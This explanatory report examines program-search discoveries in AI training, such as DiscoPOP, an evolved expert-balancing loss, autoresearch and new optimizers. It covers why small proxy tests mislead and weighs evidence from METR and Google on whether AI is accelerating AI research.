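DPO's loss always falls as ρ rises, so training always pushes toward the preferred answer. DiscoPOP's loss has a dip at a ρ of about −2.5 and a hump at about 1.5. At the start of training, when ρ is 0, it pushes slightly toward the rejected answer. A person would be unlikely to design such a loss. Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd shape may help by adding randomness, but they also suspect that it causes failures. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, perhaps because of the dip. With β at 2.5 or more, training collapsed.

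The benefits were modest:

| Test | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 (used in the search) | 7.89 | 7.92 |
| Wins against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Summaries, wins against the ones people preferred | 88.3% | 87.6% |

The win rates against GPT-4 have a margin of error of about one point. After the adjustment for length, a public DPO model scored 14.7%, almost the same as DiscoPOP. Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on the extra tests, which gives it a slight advantage on them. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.98, beat GPT-4 10.7% of the time, less often than DPO did.

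### A loss that keeps experts busy

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router picks the experts for each token. It may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained, so developers add a balancing term to the loss. This term addresses the same imbalance as the program that copies popular experts across GPUs, but does so at its source, during training.

Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve this term. For N experts and L layers, the evolved version is

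N/L × Σ f_i P_i + 0.1/L × Σ s × max(0, τ − f_i),

where the sums run over every expert in every layer. Here f_i is how often the router picks expert i, P_i is the average probability it gives that expert, and τ = 0.064/N is a minimum level of use. The first part is an existing loss that the search started from. The second part is new and applies only to experts below the minimum. The factor s rises from 0.5 when a layer's router spreads its probability evenly to 1.5 when it always favours one expert.

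The existing loss can be close to its balanced value even when a few experts get almost no tokens. With 64 experts, an even split would give each about 1.6% of the selections. The threshold τ is 0.1%, so an expert with 0.05% gets extra help but one with 0.5% doesn't.

Each evaluation trained a model with 556 million parameters on two billion tokens, so the search ran for only 30 rounds. The researchers then tested the resulting loss on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and nearly 30 billion tokens, at three strengths of the balancing term. The new loss consistently did better than the existing one, and its advantage grew at higher strengths. This is a useful test of transfer because the larger model had about five times as many parameters and 15 times as much data, though leading models are still far larger. The starting loss had already worked well in some of the most popular open models.

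### AlphaEvolve on networks and learning rules

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) also used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions, the simple formulas a neural network applies to numbers as they pass between its layers. A candidate could be any Python function that returned as many numbers as it received. The evaluator trained networks on a small artificial dataset designed to reward generalization. Some of the resulting functions still performed well on standard image tasks and did better on data unlike the training data.

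*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for rules by which programs learn to play games against one another. AlphaEvolve, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, modified two existing methods. One, counterfactual regret minimization, tracks how much better each alternative move would have been. The other trains new strategies against a growing collection of old ones. The evaluator ran each candidate on a set of small games and measured its exploitability, or how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. Exploitability is a good score because it measures a strategy's weakness directly, whereas a strategy might win games only because its opponents were bad.

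### Autoresearch and other agents

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent improve the training code of a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts new text. It keeps the edit if the result improves and undoes it otherwise. The loop has a single parent program and no population.

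Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Garry's List describes another run on eight GPUs that kept 29 of 276 changes.

The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and because the changes also worked on a model twice as deep as the one used in the search. But both models were tiny by current standards, and some of the changes were adjustments to settings rather than new methods.

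Other researchers have had agents work on the optimizer itself. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent modified Muon over more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Muon stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, so the agent looked for a way to use the memory saved. Its best version had about 5% lower perplexity than Muon and 8% lower than AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters, a size at which new optimizers often look good. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a team of agents to look for optimizers for language-model training.

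### Why small tests mislead

Scoring an optimizer properly would require training a full-sized model with it. If one run cost $10 million, testing 100 candidates would cost $1 billion. Searches therefore use a proxy task, a small, cheap training run that may predict what would help a large one. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) only trains an existing 30-billion-parameter model further, yet each evaluation still costs orders of magnitude more than in a typical program search. Most similar work stays at the scale of GPT-2, where a failed run costs little.

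Two small runs of the same code can end with different scores because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Suppose a new optimizer is 0.5% better on average, but the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 1%. With n runs of each optimizer, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1% × √(2/n).

Researchers usually want a test that wrongly flags a useless change only 5% of the time and detects a real one 80% of the time. For this, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

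n = 2 × (2.8 × 1/0.5)² ≈ 63.

That means 126 training runs to check one idea. With a single run of each, the better optimizer would come out ahead only 64% of the time. The number of runs depends heavily on the size of the gain:

| True gain | Runs of each optimizer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 2% | 4 |
| 1% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 63 |
| 0.1% | about 1,570 |

A search makes the problem worse because it picks the best of many noisy scores. Among 1,000 optimizers that are no better than the original, the luckiest single run would look about 3.2% better, more than six times the real gain in the example.

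One way to deal with noise is to test several changes together. Autoresearch's 20 changes saved an average of about 0.6% each, so a few of them may have been useless, but the 11% gain from the whole set is much easier to tell from noise. It also helps to use a steadier measure, such as validation loss (the loss on text the model has not trained on), which often varies by much less than 1%.

More runs cannot fix a proxy task that rewards the wrong thing. Real and colleagues found that all 30 of their searches evolved a learning rate that shrank during training when programs had only a short time to train, but only 3 of 30 did when programs made ten times as many passes through the data. A rule from a short proxy task may therefore work well mainly in short training runs. For instance, the optimizer in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* reacts faster to recent gradients than Adam does, which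 may suit the 500-step runs that produced it.

Chen and colleagues found that some searches overfit to the proxy task, with scores on it still rising as scores on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. This happened after 15% of the programs in one search and 90% in another. They responded with a filter similar to AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade. Only programs that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy went on to one 100 times larger. This helped, but the final uses could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy task.

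A proxy task can also come from a different field. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes using search to find a preference loss on simulated robots and then applying it to language models. DiscoPOP's search scored each loss on the kind of conversation it was meant to improve, which avoids the transfer between fields but takes more compute per evaluation.

### Speed-ups that shrink with size

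Even a careful comparison can mislead if the old optimizer has poor settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested AdamW and ten alternatives, including Lion and Muon, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had often claimed that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, but many had used a standard recipe with a learning rate far too low for small models. Correcting that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters.

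Wen and colleagues tuned the settings of every optimizer separately. They then measured how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. These are the approximate speed-ups of the best alternatives:

| Model size | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4 times |
| 300 to 520 million | 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | 1.1 times |

The fastest optimizers all treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their extra calculations can make each step up to 10% longer even in a good implementation, which could cancel most or all of a 1.1-fold speed-up. Muon also did no better than AdamW on practical tests of the 1.2-billion-parameter models, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%.

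Lion did not beat AdamW overall. It needed at most 5% more data, but its disadvantage grew with model size. That is a poor sign for using Lion to train large language models, although it uses less memory than AdamW.

The ranking also changed during training, because the learning rate usually falls toward the end and some optimizers benefit from this more than others. A search that stops its test runs early could pick the wrong optimizer. Muon was best with moderate amounts of data, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it when there was much more.

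Wen and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and predicted from the results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a moderate amount of data. The choices of several AI companies suggest that this prediction may be too pessimistic.

### Which rules do large models use?

Muon and Lion both start from a running average of the gradients. Lion replaces each number in the average with its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount. Muon treats the average as a matrix, which stretches space more in some directions than others, and makes the stretches roughly equal. For a one-by-one matrix, this is the same as taking the sign.

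The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models trained with Muon. It also repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW, but Wen and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. Still, developers of such expensive models have good reason to test an optimizer before using it, so their choice is some evidence that Muon helps at large scale. They may have chosen it partly because it uses less memory.

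| Discovered rule | Largest test described above | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| PowerSign and AddSign | ImageNet models | none in a leading model |
| Lion | 7.5-billion-parameter language model | Google's search ads |
| DiscoPOP | 7-billion-parameter language model | research only |
| ShinkaEvolve's balancing loss | 2.7-billion-parameter language model | research only |
| Autoresearch's changes | model on the level of GPT-2 | Karpathy's own small models |

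Chen and colleagues report that Google deployed Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads. This deployment makes Lion the clearest success, but the search that found it used random mutations rather than a language model. Companies rarely publish every detail of how they train their best models, so some may use other rules found by program search.

Lion's search could hardly have found an optimizer like Muon, because it lacked the functions needed to build the more advanced matrix-based methods. A language model that writes ordinary Python has no such restriction, but program search may still have to compete with mathematical derivation. Muon equalizes the stretches by applying a polynomial several times, and its inventors had left room to improve the coefficients. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes how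 a team solved for the best coefficients at each step, though choosing a few numbers to minimize an error also looks like an ideal task for program search. The team's coefficients are now a core part of Muon.

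## Do these gains add up to AI that improves itself?

In a narrow sense, they already do, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A gain that small changes little unless many more follow or each one makes the next one larger. AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, but no one has published a measurement of how much of that comes from program search.

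### Four routes to a better model

A discovery can improve the next model in four ways:

| Route | Documented use | Known gain | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Gemini's training code | 1% of training time | Days to search, months until the next model |
| Better chips | Google's next TPUs | Not published | Often years |
| Better training rules | None in a leading language model | 11% of training time for a very small model | At least one large training run |
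| Training on what the search found | None, only a proposal | Unknown | One model generation |

The evidence is strongest for faster training, because Google already trains Gemini with AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing up matrices. But faster code leads to a more capable model only if Google puts the saved time to good use, such as longer training or extra experiments. Google then has to finish the new model before AlphaEvolve can run on it. The 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered in Google's data centres could help in the same way, but Google has not said how much of it goes to AI research.

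Improvements to chips take longer to have an effect because designing a chip often takes years. Google may train several generations of Gemini before a chip with an improved circuit is ready. That chip then speeds up everything that runs on it, but nobody outside Google knows how much AlphaEvolve's changes contribute to the speedup.

A better training rule could spread faster than a chip, but a developer needs an expensive training run to be sure that the rule helps a large model.

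Novikov and colleagues describe distillation, which means training a model on the search's results, as a natural next step. AlphaEvolve may need thousands of model calls to turn a crude program into a good one. The next model could train on pairs of crude and good programs and learn to make the same improvement in a few calls. Searches with that model could then start from a higher level, so Novikov and colleagues expect distillation to help AlphaEvolve as well as the model.

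It is unclear how much training a model on finished programs would help, because the model may learn the answers to old problems without getting better at new ones. Wang and colleagues found that some skill carried over to new problems, but only in a very small model. In a May 2026 announcement, Novikov and colleagues listed synthetic data generation and neural network building blocks among the areas where AlphaEvolve had contributed. Google could use both in developing a new Gemini model, but Novikov and colleagues do not describe how Google uses them.

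In their 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues called the gains so far "moderate" and said each feedback loop took months. They expected more discoveries once people saw the value of building reliable evaluators for more problems. Their 2026 update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the gains have grown.

### What a 1% gain adds up to

Training time halves after about 69 successive savings of 1%, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. That would take more than 34 years at one saving every six months, or about three and a half years at ten every six months. The savings also have to come from many parts of the code, since the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up took only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

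Companies also gain computing power by buying more chips. If a company doubles its computing power every year, that power grows by 1% about every five days, so a single 1% saving puts the company about five days ahead of where it would have been.

The picture changes if each gain makes the next one larger. Let g be the first cycle's gain in training speed, and let each later gain be k times the one before. If k is less than 1, the gains add up to about

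g(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = g/(1 − k).

With a first gain of 1% and k = 0.5, the total is about 2%, however long the process runs. If k is 1 or more, the total has no ceiling. Here are the results when every gain multiplies the speed already reached:

| k | After 10 cycles | After 30 cycles | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% faster | 2.0% faster | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% faster | 10.0% faster | 10.5% |
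| 1 | 10.5% faster | 35% faster | none |
| 1.1 | 17% faster | 4.8 times as fast | none |

If a cycle takes six months, 30 cycles take 15 years. After three cycles, the total gain is 2.7% for k = 0.9 and 3.3% for k = 1.1. Both round to 3%, so early results do little to show which row applies. Google has published only one figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders cannot estimate k.

Better models should raise k, since AlphaEvolve gets better results with stronger ones. New evaluators would also raise it by letting the search work on more code. But easy gains run out. A kernel already close to the hardware limit, for example, can't get much faster. Computing power also limits how many experiments can be run, even if better models generate more ideas to test.

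Even a steady k of 1 would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because each new Gemini model also benefits from more chips, more data and more human research. If a new version of AlphaEvolve finds another 1% gain because Google doubled its computing power, the previous 1% gain contributed almost nothing to it.

### Is AI research speeding up?

One way around this problem is to measure the pace of AI research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

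Both findings can be true. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes only 27% less time, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

A nonprofit that evaluates AI models found a much larger change at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is a single index that Anthropic calculates from its models' benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for the rate of improvement since October 2025:

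| Estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but they are much less sure of this. If the rate has doubled and their guess is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

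Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because METR agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

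The assessment also has limits that more openness would not remove. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

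Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's research work is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Judging from METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

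### Why the two companies' results can differ

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic has sped up and Google has not, or not by as much. The companies have different models and may use them differently in research.

They also differ in scope, since Google's conclusion is about the whole process of research and development, whereas METR's main figure is about benchmark scores. A company's models could do much better on benchmarks without the company carrying out research projects any faster. METR gives two possible reasons why its estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

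Benchmark scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to automated research, such as human researchers developing a new type of model. The research group Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

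Conversely, a company's progress could look steady even though AI was doing a growing share of the work. If new ideas become harder to find, the company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate.

The word "significant" is also imprecise. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.4 times and AI were responsible for half of the gain, AI would be adding 20% to the old rate, and companies might disagree about whether that is significant.

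Neither result isolates the effect of program search. METR's 80% covers every use of AI at Anthropic, including agents that write ordinary code, and Google's finding covers AI research as a whole. A 1% saving in training time would be far too small to show up in an estimate that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

### The case that progress will compound

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. The argument has three steps:

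1. Models improve because of more training compute and because of better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. For example, if they used to supply half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.
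2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power has not grown faster than usual, the effective amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

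Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. The estimate is close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff report informally, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

Kwa (2026) estimates the productivity gain from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. This is Kwa's personal view, which others at METR dispute, and AI-written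 code may well be longer than necessary.

If better models speed up researchers, the researchers produce even better models sooner, which speed them up further, so the gains compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar estimate for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

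The idea of AI that improves itself is older than these measurements. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

### The case that it will fade

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that ideas need testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

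rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the computing power as well raises that to about 4.8 times, and making progress ten times as fast takes ten times as much of both.

Tadepalli's own aim is to estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. As AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting the added computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The added computing power also weakens the second step of Cotra's argument, which assumes that computing power grew only at its usual rate. Under the equation, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times the labour if computing power follows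 its old trend, but only 3 times if it is double the trend.

An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on computing power. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of the algorithms doubles the amount of AI labour, but that the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives:

| Research compute | Research speed after each doubling | Time for the next doubling | Time for ten doublings |
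|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles as well | 2 times | 20% shorter | 4.5 years |
| Stays the same | 1.46 times | 9% longer | 15.4 years |

Progress keeps accelerating with enough computing power and slows down without it, although the models and the supply of ideas are the same in both rows. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a fixed size, which supports the compounding view, but researchers who want to improve larger models may need larger experiments.

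The equation may even overstate what AI labour can achieve. It implies that unlimited labour could produce unlimited progress on a fixed number of chips, which is hard to believe if testing each idea takes at least one training run.

Program search can ease the shortage of computing power a little. If Google used a 1% saving entirely for research, and its research compute rose by 1%, the equation implies that software progress would be about 0.45% faster, which adds less than two days of progress over a year.

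The same shortage limits larger gains. A search can time thousands of kernels in an afternoon, but each kernel accounts for only a small part of training. A better optimizer affects the entire training run, but confirming that it works can take many such runs. A quick test that reliably predicted the results of large runs would ease the shortage. Kon and colleagues' agents built such tests for processor design, where the full test took about a day. For a leading language model, the full test is a training run that can take months.
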